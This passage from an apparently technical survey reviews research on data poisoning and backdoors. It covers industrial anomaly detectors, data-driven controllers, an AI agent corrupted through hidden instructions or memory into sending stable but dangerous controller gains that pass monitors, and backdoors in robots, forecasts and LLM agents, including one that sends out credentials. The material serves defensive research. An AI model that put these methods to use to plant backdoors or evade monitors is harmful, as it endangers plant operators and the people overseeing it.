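The added signals are probably not why poisoning failed in 2020. For two of the attacks, poisoning succeeded in 2021 against a detector with the same four signals and threshold that had blocked it in 2020. A plant should therefore not rely on a few extra signals for protection, although neither study tested a detector that monitors all 51.

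### Seven simulated attacks

All seven attacks falsified a tank's level sensor so that the controller would let the tank overflow or pump it dry. The simpler of the two poisoning methods, interpolation, moves the false signal step by step from normal towards the planned attack and takes a smaller step whenever the next one would raise an alarm. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, calculates how each change to the false signal would affect the retrained network. The table gives the number of poisoning samples interpolation needed. Each sample is one stretch of false signal, and the software retrained the detector after every sample. Sequence length is the number of time steps in a block.

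| SWaT attack | False level reading | Intended result | Threshold | Samples at length 2 | Samples at length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises by 1 mm per second | Tank runs dry, pump damage | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps above the danger level | Tank runs dry, pump damage | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls by 1 mm per second | Overflow | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Drops below the low set point | Overflow | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
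| 32 | Jumps above the danger level | Tank runs dry, pump damage | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps above the high set point | Tank runs dry, pump damage | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | Drops below the danger level | Overflow | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

Kravchik and colleagues tested each attack at four sequence lengths, for a total of 28 combinations. Interpolation succeeded in 25 and back-gradient optimisation in 20. The gradual attacks, numbers 3 and 16, were the easiest to hide. At a threshold of 0.2 they needed only one or two poisoning samples at any sequence length, because a slow change causes little error to begin with. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.1 to make the test informative.

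The number of samples matters because each one takes time. If a plant retrains once a week and the intruder gets one sample into each round, the 32 samples for attack 36 take more than seven months. The intruder has to keep control of the sensor throughout, while genuine drift can undo the poisoning or an operator may notice the odd readings. In many of the tests on artificial signals, the poison needed was several times larger than the original training set. Kravchik and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors have some inherent robustness.

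The tests also gave the attacker several advantages, including full knowledge of the detector and its schedule. Kravchik and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because state-sponsored groups often carry out attacks on industrial systems, and add that an attacker who does not know the schedule can space the samples further apart. Each detector monitored only three or four signals. The data were recorded in advance, so the rest of the plant could not respond to the false readings. On artificial signals, each step of the calculation took about 30 to 90 seconds, which is too slow to adapt the poison while the plant runs.

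### When the plant responds to the false readings

In their 2022 study, Kravchik and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. They first repeated the recorded-data tests on two other water datasets, one from a simulated distribution network and one from a physical testbed. At least one of the two methods succeeded at every sequence length they tried.

They then used artificial signals to test attackers who knew less about the detector. Poison prepared for one detector worked only some of the time on a detector trained with a different optimisation method. Poison designed for short sequences usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but rarely the other way round. These tests favoured the attacker because the software added all the poison at once and skipped the check for alarms. When the defender used a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, all 70 attempts failed. The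 poison reduced the convolutional network's error on the attack by about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to prevent an alarm.

The most realistic test used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 41 measurements and, in this version, 20 controllers. The attacker controlled one sensor and wanted to force a shutdown elsewhere in the plant. In one attack, the false reading exaggerates the flow of liquid out of a vessel, so the controller closes the outlet valve and liquid builds up. When the false reading ends, the controller reopens the valve, and the surge pushes the next vessel over its safety limit.

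Poisoning this plant was difficult because the controllers reacted to every false reading, which disturbed other signals that the detector monitored. Early attempts set off alarms this way. The poisoning could also expose the intruder by shutting the plant down too soon. In one series of tests, a plant that had already been through four rounds of poisoning shut down more often at every attack strength. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started.

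To deal with this, the researchers trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alarms in each of the four attacks. After 4 to 11 poisoning samples, it raised none in three of them. In the fourth it raised 71, but only immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

To achieve this, the researchers trained the shutdown model for one attack on 19,537 simulated cases and had at least 518 for each of the other attacks. An intruder could hardly run so many trials on a real plant without causing the shutdowns the model is meant to predict, and would need an accurate simulator. Still, the simulation shows that poisoning can be possible even when the plant reacts to it.

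### Lower thresholds and longer sequences

The same studies tested three changes that make a detector harder to poison. One is a lower threshold, which means each poisoning step must be smaller to go unnoticed. Attack 16 needed at most two poisoning samples at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, it needed three with the shortest sequences and failed with all longer ones. For attack 7, the number of samples needed rose as the threshold fell, until poisoning no longer worked.

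Longer sequences help because each false reading has to be consistent with a longer history, and they reduce accuracy only slightly. Kravchik and colleagues measured detection across all the SWaT attacks with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 (best) and accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The score was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40. However, six of the seven attacks still succeeded at length 30, so longer sequences mainly delay an attack.

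The third change is to run a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side and count an alarm from either one. On artificial signals, hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 samples against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone, and 62 against both together. The result is promising, but it comes from one of the easier test settings, and the researchers reported only two attack sizes.

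A tighter threshold causes more false alarms, and the SWaT tests probably understate how many. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without any false alarm on the SWaT data. But those data cover only eleven days at one plant, and Shi and colleagues found that normal readings can later drift well past a threshold chosen on training data. Even a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 86 false alarms a day if it judged one reading per second.

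Operators who receive too many false alarms may stop responding to them. Kloft and Laskov describe a separate attack in which the attacker sends junk data until the operator switches the detector off. A tight threshold makes this attack easier. It also interferes with retraining, because the software leaves out readings that raised an alarm. If genuine drift exceeds the threshold, the detector cannot adapt to it and keeps raising false alarms until an engineer intervenes. A plant therefore has to keep the threshold above the largest genuine drift between two rounds of retraining.

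### Attack data in an offline training set

All the attacks described so far depend on frequent automatic retraining. In 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors trained offline instead, again with SWaT data.

Each detector learned from normal readings only. The researchers contaminated this training data in three ways:

- Random injection added attack readings chosen at random and treated them as normal.
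- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise left the number of readings unchanged but added small random errors to some normal ones.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data, and the researchers ran every combination three times. For most of the detectors, the clean training data consisted of about 277,000 normal readings. At one reading per second, that is just over three days of records, and 1% contamination is about 46 minutes of attack data.

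After training, the researchers set each detector's threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, and then tested the detector on further clean data. They compared the results mainly by F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of alarms that are genuine. Recall, $R$, is the share of attack readings that raise an alarm. The score is high only when both are high. The best detector on clean data scored 0.881 and missed about 20% of attacks, which implies that roughly 98% of its alarms were genuine. A detector that raised an alarm on every reading would score about 0.22, because 12% of the readings were attacks.

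| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 after clean training | Attacks missed after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 time steps | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the data are around it | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Spread of angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one time step | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
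| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in reconstruction from a few main directions | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to the large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
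| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre estimated without outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five most accurate detectors on clean data also lost the most accuracy. With 1% random injection, the sequence autoencoder's score fell from 0.88 to 0.44, and the angle-based detector's from 0.87 to 0.31. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to about 0.57 at 10% injection. In their worst cases, the local outlier factor, angle-based and nearest-neighbour detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than if they had raised an alarm on every reading. PCA's score never fell by more than 0.045.

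The methods probably differ because a small group of readings can influence some more than others. The nearest-neighbour detector checks only the fifth-nearest training reading, so if the training data contains five attack readings of one kind, a similar attack will look normal, however much clean data there is. PCA summarises the whole dataset in a few directions, and 1% of the readings barely affect them. The sequence autoencoder is probably vulnerable because it is large enough to learn the attack patterns as well as the normal ones. Kravchik and Shabtai had already suggested that their network resisted poisoning partly because it had few parameters.

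Similarity-targeted injection usually did less harm than random injection at low levels, perhaps because it added only a narrow range of attack readings. At 10%, it severely damaged several of the detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours. Feature noise had little effect on any detector. The noise was only 15% of each signal's usual variation and pushed readings up as often as down, so much of it would average out. Ozbek and colleagues did not test pushing readings steadily in one direction, as an intruder does when falsifying a level sensor and as Kravchik and colleagues did in their tests.

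All these figures come from one small plant, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others. They also split most of the readings at random between training and test data, so an injected reading can come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps only seconds apart. This probably makes the damage to the neighbour-based detectors greater than it would be for an attack absent from the training data.

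The clean data used to set the thresholds, by contrast, makes the results look better than they might be in practice. If a plant's training files contain attack recordings, its calibration files may well contain them too. A plant with clean, labelled attack data could also use it to check the finished detector, and a fall from 0.88 to 0.44 would be obvious. Plants without such data are in the most danger, and the study gives no direct estimate for them.

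### Choosing between accuracy and robustness

With clean training data, PCA misses 31% of attack readings and the plain autoencoder misses 20%. An operator who chooses PCA for its robustness accepts the extra misses in return for protection against contamination that may never happen. Based on the largest losses in the table, the autoencoder has the higher expected F1 score if the chance of heavily contaminated training data is below about 21%, and PCA does above that. This is only a rough guide, because F1 doesn't account for the damage a missed attack causes. PCA also trains much faster, in 1.5 seconds compared with 117 for the plain autoencoder, so engineers can easily retrain it on different selections of files and compare the results.

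PCA's robustness may not extend to deliberate poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues added existing attack recordings that weren't designed for any particular detector, which simulates careless file handling reasonably well. Rubinstein's attackers knew that the detector used PCA, chose their extra traffic to shift its main directions, and multiplied the number of missed attacks by six. Nobody has yet compared all eleven detectors against poison designed for each one.

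## Controllers built or adjusted from corrupted data

A detector trained on false readings can only fail to raise an alarm, but a controller moves valves and motors. A controller built from false records can therefore cause damage after the intruder has left, even if every live sensor reading is correct. How this happens depends on what makes a feedback loop stable.

### Feedback and stability

Suppose a heater warms a tank of water, and let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the water is above its set point. Once a minute, the controller measures $x$ and changes the heating by an amount $u$. One minute later the difference from the set point is

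$$x' = 0.5x + u$$

If the controller does nothing, the difference halves every minute. With the rule $u = -0.5x$, the controller cancels the remaining half, and the water reaches its set point in one minute. With the stronger rule $u = -2x$, the equation becomes $x' = -1.5x$, so water that is 1 degree too warm is 1.5 degrees too cold a minute later, then 2.25 degrees too warm. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the loop is unstable, although the tank was stable without a controller.

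In general, if $x' = ax + bu$ and the rule is $u = kx$, then

$$x' = (a + bk)\,x$$

and the loop is stable when $a + bk$ lies between −1 and 1. The number $k$ is the gain. Most plants have several interacting variables, so $x$ and $u$ become lists of numbers, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ become matrices $A$, $B$ and $K$. The eigenvalues of $A + BK$ then take the place of $a + bk$. Each one is the factor by which a particular pattern of deviations grows or shrinks at every step, and the loop is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. The size of the largest is the spectral radius.

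### Controllers computed from recorded data

Engineers traditionally work out $A$ and $B$ from physics, or fit them to measurements, and then choose $K$. In data-driven control they compute $K$ from a recorded experiment without writing down a physical model. This saves a lot of work on plants whose variables interact in complicated ways. It also removes a step where someone might have checked the model against what they know about the equipment.

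In one step of the tank's record, the engineers start from $x = 1$, leave the heating unchanged ($u = 0$) and measure 0.5. In another, they start from $x = 1$, set $u = 1$ and measure 1.5. These two steps determine that $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. Some data-driven methods extract the same information from these numbers without calculating $a$ and $b$ explicitly.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, were by their own account the first to analyse what happens when someone alters the data used to design a controller. They wrote the attack as two nested optimisations, with controller design as the inner problem. In simulation, small but carefully chosen changes could make the loop unstable. They also found that more varied test signals, which help the designer find the best controller, may make the attack more effective. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere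 (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, used a validated digital replica of the KTH Live-In Lab, a research building in Stockholm, to show that a subtle change to the data was enough to make a building controller much worse.

The method in the first of these papers searches for a damaging change and finds a local optimum. It does not guarantee that the resulting controller will be unstable, and the attacker has to know how the designer computes the controller.

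### A shift that makes every stabilising design fail

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can corrupt the data so that every controller that stabilises the apparent plant makes the real one unstable. The attacker alters the recorded states so that the plant appears to follow $A + \delta I$ instead of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a number the attacker chooses. This adds $\delta$ to every eigenvalue, and the attack is guaranteed to work if $|\delta| \ge 2$.

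For the tank, the attacker can add twice the starting value to each recorded result. The two measurements of 0.5 and 1.5 become 2.5 and 3.5, and the designer concludes that

$$x' = 2.5x + u$$

This looks like a tank that overheats by itself and needs a strong correction. The designer chooses $u = -2.5x$, which should bring the apparent tank to its set point in one step. In the real tank it gives

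$$x' = 0.5x - 2.5x = -2x$$

A deviation of 1 degree becomes −2, then 4, −8 and 16, doubling and changing sign every minute.

A more cautious designer would do no better. Any gain $k$ that stabilises the apparent tank puts $2.5 + k$ between −1 and 1. The true factor, $0.5 + k$, is always 2 lower, so it lies between −3 and −1, where every value makes the loop unstable. The proof for several variables is the same. If $\tilde{\lambda}$ is an eigenvalue of the apparent loop and $\lambda$ the matching one of the real loop, then $\lambda = \tilde{\lambda} - \delta$, and

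$$|\lambda| \ge |\delta| - |\tilde{\lambda}| > 2 - 1 = 1$$

With a smaller shift, the outcome depends on which control rule the designer chooses. If $\delta = 1.5$, the tank appears to follow $x' = 2x + u$. The rule $u = -1.2x$ stabilises both the apparent tank, with a factor of 0.8, and the real one, with a factor of −0.7. The rule $u = -2x$ still makes the real tank unstable. Digge and colleagues prove that for any shift below 2, at least one design stabilises both plants, so the attack may succeed but is not certain to.

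The attacker needs only read and write access to the recorded states, not knowledge of the plant's equations or the design method. But the proof assumes that the plant is linear, that sensors measure every state variable, and that the test inputs vary enough to reveal how the plant responds. It also assumes that the engineers put the controller into service without checking it on fresh data. In the tank example, one true measurement would expose the problem, because the design predicts a deviation of 0 and the thermometer shows −2. The deviations can't keep doubling in a real tank, because the heater eventually reaches full power or switches off, and independent safety equipment may stop the process before then.

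The altered record can also look odd. If the archive stores each step as a separate pair of "before" and "after" values, the attacker can change the second value and leave the first alone. In a continuous recording, the result of one step is also the start of the next, so the attacker has to change the whole series consistently. Digge and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a series, but its values soon grow very large. If nobody touches the heating, the true tank reading falls from 1 degree to about 0.001 in ten steps, while a falsified recording with $\delta = 2$ would have to reach about 9,500.

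If a plant is stable without a controller, the falsified data describe an unstable plant for every choice of $\delta$, because all the plant's eigenvalues are below 1 in size and adding or subtracting 2 pushes every one of them above 1. An engineer who knows that the tank settles by itself should therefore reject the data. Software that computes a controller directly from the archived data won't make this check unless someone builds it in.

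Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated batch reactor with four state variables, two inputs and 15 time steps of test data. The design software reported a valid controller, but when it was applied to the simulated reactor, every eigenvalue exceeded 1 in magnitude and the deviations grew exponentially. The attack still worked when they added moderate measurement noise. They suggest that smaller shifts, aimed at the patterns of deviation closest to instability, might also be enough, but leave this to later work.

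Other attacks can be harder to detect with a particular statistical test. In a simulation in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, altered data produced an unstable controller while leaving a standard anomaly score almost at zero. However, this attacker had to know the plant's true equations.

### Limits of checking the stored data

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no test using only the dataset can certify it as clean. In their setting, the operator keeps the inputs and some of the sensor records in protected storage, and an attacker can change the other records in any way.

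Suppose an archive contains a protected record of a tank's level and an unprotected record of its outflow. In one possible plant, the stored outflow is correct. In another, the true outflow was higher by half the level, and an intruder subtracted that amount from each stored value. The two archives are identical, so any test that accepts the correct one must also accept the falsified one.

Extra sensors and the knowledge that the intruder altered only a few records can help when engineers know how each measurement depends on the plant's state, because they can then check the sensors against one another. In purely data-driven control, that relationship has to be learned from the data, so neither solves the problem. Outside information can distinguish the two plants. An engineer who knows the dimensions of the outlet pipe might rule one out, and a long enough stretch of data known to be clean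 can also help. The theorem rules out only certainty based on the archive alone, so a detector may still catch many real attacks.

Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected data cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. For any plant consistent with the protected records, some attack could have produced whatever the unprotected records contain, so they never rule that plant out. A designer who wants the best guaranteed performance against every possible attack can therefore ignore them. Unprotected data can still be useful in ordinary operation, when they are probably correct.

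The same reasoning applies to hard safety limits. If the outflow must stay below some value and its record is unprotected, operators can never use the archive to rule out a plant that breaks the limit. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that operators should put every measurement with a hard safety limit in protected storage.

### Using live measurements to repair the archive

Secure DeePC, the remedy proposed by Shinohara and colleagues, builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC). At each step, DeePC searches for weighted combinations of stretches from the archive that match the latest measurements. It forecasts by applying the same weights to the data that followed those stretches, so false data in the archive produces false forecasts. DeePC chooses the combination whose forecast best follows the target within the plant's limits, applies the first part of the planned input, and repeats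 the process.

Secure DeePC works in two phases:

1. The controller uses only the protected records and adds a small random signal to its commands. The random signal makes the live inputs vary enough to reveal how the plant responds.
2. The software uses live measurements to learn how the unprotected quantities depend on recent inputs and protected measurements. It applies this relationship to the old archive and recalculates almost all the unprotected values. Any difference from the stored values reveals what the attacker changed. The controller then switches to the repaired archive.

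This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the live measurements are new information.

The researchers simulated a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. The archive held 120 samples, or 12 seconds, of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle. Only the speed record was unprotected, and the attack subtracted the position from it. Ordinary DeePC lost control in all 20 trials. A version that permanently ignored the speed record followed the target well but broke the speed limit. Secure DeePC cannot enforce a limit on an unprotected quantity in its first phase, so it broke the speed limit slightly at the start, but it obeyed all limits after the switch. With these settings, the theory guarantees enough variation in the inputs within 39 steps, or about four seconds, though a slow industrial process could need much longer.

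The method requires clean live measurements, so it would not help against the intruder in the opening illustration, who controls the level sensor. It also needs enough protected sensors to determine the plant's whole state. The proof covers only linear plants with noise-free measurements. With noise, the software can no longer recover the archive exactly. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data, and simultaneous attacks on stored and live data, for future work.

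### New settings from a corrupted AI agent

Some recent designs let an AI agent change a controller's settings while the plant is running. In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu (2026) analysed what an attacker could do through such an agent by corrupting its memory, hiding instructions in text it reads, or replacing its output on the way to the controller. They assumed that both the agent and the controller check every new gain and reject any that would make the control loop unstable.

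Passing this check means that deviations eventually die away, but they can grow a great deal first. Consider two linked variables:

$$p' = 0.9p + 10q, \qquad q' = 0.9q$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is stable. If $p$ starts at 0 and $q$ at 1, $p$ rises to 10, 18 and 24.3 in the first three steps, peaks at about 38.7 after nine, and falls below 1 again after 63. If $p$ were a pressure, the vessel might burst long before then. The spectral radius doesn't show this danger because it describes only how deviations behave in the long run.

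Eslami and Yu measure the temporary swing by the largest factor by which the loop can enlarge an initial deviation:

$$\Gamma = \max_{k \ge 0} \left\| A_{\text{loop}}^{\,k} \right\|$$

Here $A_{\text{loop}}$ is the matrix that carries the plant's state from one step to the next under the current gain, $k$ counts the steps, and the double bars denote the most a matrix can enlarge a vector. They prove that $\Gamma$ has no upper limit if the check accepts any spectral radius below 1 and the attacker can create suitable links between variables.

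A common kind of monitor would also miss the change. It runs a model alongside the plant and raises an alarm when the plant's measured output differs from the model's prediction. The model receives the same commands as the plant, so a bad gain affects both in the same way and the difference stays small.

The case study simulates the sideways motion of a vehicle with front and rear steering. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and the agent can change its settings once a second. With the original settings, the spectral radius was 0.854 and $\Gamma$ was 3.07. Eslami and Yu generated 1,000 random changes and chose the one with the largest swing among those that kept the spectral radius within 0.91. Its spectral radius of 0.908 was comfortably stable by the check, but $\Gamma$ rose to 244.3, 79.5 times the original value. The peak came one second after the change, leaving a person little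 time to react.

The figure of 244.3 comes from a linear model and the worst possible starting deviation. A real vehicle's steering would reach its mechanical limit well before the deviation grew that much, and the driver could lose control at that point. The change was also about as large as the original settings, so a simple cap on the size of each update might have blocked it.

An attacker can get around such a cap by making many small changes. In a second test, the settings moved slightly at each update, and the loop became unstable after 138 updates in one direction and 149 in another, or a little over two minutes at one update per second. The check would reject the first unstable setting, but by then the vehicle would already recover much more slowly from disturbances. A formula for the number of updates guaranteed to be safe gave only 2, which is too cautious to be much use here.

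Eslami and Yu propose monitoring the stability margin, which is 1 minus the spectral radius, and $\Gamma$ for every new gain. A steady fall in the margin would reveal gradual changes, and a fixed limit on $\Gamma$ would block a single harmful change. Authenticating messages between the agent and the controller would stop an intruder from replacing them in transit, but it would not stop a corrupted agent from sending bad settings. These proposals are preliminary, and the case study did not test them as detectors. Calculating either quantity also requires a correct model of the plant. If engineers estimated that model from shifted data, the monitor would accept the tank controller that doubles every deviation.

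### Reinforcement-learning controllers in simulation and on a robot

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It can learn a backdoor if some training situations contain a trigger and an attacker makes the wrong action look correct in them. In simulations in *UNIDOOR* (2025), activating the backdoor made a controller fail every time at balancing a pole on a cart and at driving a car up a steep hill.

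Physical equipment is less predictable. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested four attack methods on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot that used a camera and a laser distance sensor to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor that changed the camera image but did not affect the laser readings, which varied from run to run. The researchers trained all the controllers in a simulator and then installed them on the robot.

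Three earlier methods, which their developers had tested mainly in simulation, triggered the chosen behaviour in 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0% of trials. The researchers' method reached 83.5%. It trains the controller on versions of the patch that vary in pattern, size and lighting, and inserts them at the moments that influence learning most. With one fixed patch, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. Without a patch on the floor, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean robot, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

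The attack altered only 5% of the training steps, but it needs more access than that figure suggests, because the published procedure also adds an extra training step that pushes the controller towards the attacker's chosen command. An attacker who can do this resembles a dishonest supplier more than an intruder who edits an archive. The robot moved at no more than 0.22 metres per second in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. The test shows that such a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to real equipment, but it gives no success rate for an industrial machine.

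### Corrupted forecasts

A forecasting model can disrupt a plant even if it doesn't control any equipment directly. Electricity networks use forecasts of demand and of solar and wind output to decide when to charge batteries and buy power. The simplest attack changes the historical data behind these forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates tampering with the demand history used by a standard regression model. Raising some of the old values makes the model overestimate demand, which wastes money. Lowering them makes it underestimate demand, which an attacker would do to cause blackouts. The paper cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts as a reason for concern, but the forecasting errors it studies come from simulated changes.

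Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, studied a backdoor instead. Their model accurately forecasts the output of local energy sources such as solar panels until a trigger appears in the recent readings, then produces a false forecast designed to disrupt the power network. They simulated three operating tasks on four standard test networks with between 13 and 123 connection points. The table gives averages over the four networks. The gap is how much worse the result was than that of the best plan possible with a perfect forecast.

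| Task | Gap with clean model | Gap with triggered backdoor | Limit violations with clean model | Limit violations with triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling power purchases and storage | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus electric-car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The main effect was therefore on how well the network ran. Violations of operating limits, chiefly voltages more than 5% from their nominal value, rose three- to sevenfold but stayed below 1% on average. A case study on the network with 33 connection points shows how the losses arose. The triggered model forecast too much solar power, so the operator's software did not charge the battery enough beforehand. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. Two of the voltage controls, a transformer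 setting and the capacitor banks, were unaffected. The outcome was worse if the operator could not reduce car charging, because the software then found no plan that satisfied all the limits.

Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data were barely better than chance at spotting the poisoned data, with AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505. But the attacker needs access to the data twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to insert the trigger. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the model's structure or training details, yet their procedure trains the forecasting model and the trigger generator together. As with the robot, the results apply more to a compromised supplier than to an intruder who changes only stored readings.

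Forecasts can also go wrong without poisoning. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who falsifies the weather data that a trained load-forecasting model uses. The resulting errors can make it impossible to carry out a plan for restoring power after an outage. This is evasion, so the forecasts recover once the model receives correct weather data again.

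### Fault detection and predictive maintenance

Predictive maintenance models estimate when a machine will need repair. A backdoored model might classify a worn bearing as healthy, and the machine would then run until it broke down. The nearest published test is of models that detect and locate faults in systems such as power grids. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports that a backdoor succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned, which is more than five weeks of data in a plant that trains on a year of evenly spaced records. The result is only indirectly relevant to maintenance, because recognising an existing fault is a different task from predicting one weeks ahead.

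## Why the learned behaviour can outlast the intruder

Locking an intruder out of the network stops the supply of false data, but it does not undo what an AI system has already learned. The corruption can survive in a model's weights, in stored training data, in an agent's memory, and in new data produced by the system's own actions. Each of these places needs a different remedy. For example, further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor in the weights but has no effect on a false note in an agent's memory.

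### Backdoors in a model's weights

To test whether backdoors in language models persist, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing vulnerable code, and then applied standard safety training. As Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, some of these behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model against inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better without removing their response to it.

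Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pointed out that this experiment planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used in the initial training of models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. They then put the models through the two usual stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant.

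Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One trigger made the models write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. This attack survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Another trigger made the models repeat confidential instructions. The third attack needed no trigger and biased the models towards chosen products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although their answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present. This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour because they were trained on about 5% of the usual dataset.

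In later experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. Backdoors that started at nearly 100% success weakened at different rates, depending on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into training. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

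A short calculation shows what the rate depends on. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's behaviour. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of this loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One small clean training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g_c$, so

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

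If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so clean training raises the backdoor loss and erases the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training does not affect the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. They then chose a trigger that raised the cosine similarity between the two gradients from 0.20 to 0.60 (1 means the same direction). After clean fine-tuning on one language task, the ordinary trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the chosen trigger's stayed at 100%. The formula alone would not predict the ordinary trigger's decline, because a similarity of 0.20 is still positive.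 The formula describes a single small step, and Cui and colleagues measured the similarity at only one layer of the network.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on agents that write software. The trigger was a code comment, and the planted behaviour was a command that sends credentials to the attacker. After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of completed work, then applied reinforcement learning on clean tasks. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which they had made stronger and more compatible with clean training before handing over the model.

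| Model size | Backdoor | Success after clean fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

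Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the ordinary backdoors, which all started at 100%. Additional fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model weakened its backdoor further but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, probably because it only penalises what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never issues the malicious command and is never penalised for it. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so changes of one or two points mean little.

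In both studies, the attacker trains the whole model and then supplies it to the victim. An intruder who only edits a plant's records can't tune the gradients this way, so the results for ordinary backdoors are a better guide to that case.

An operator who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't directly train the system to ignore that trigger. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method on an agent with 8 billion parameters. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In the rest, the old trigger still worked, wholly or partly, or now set off the new behaviour. After both steps, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

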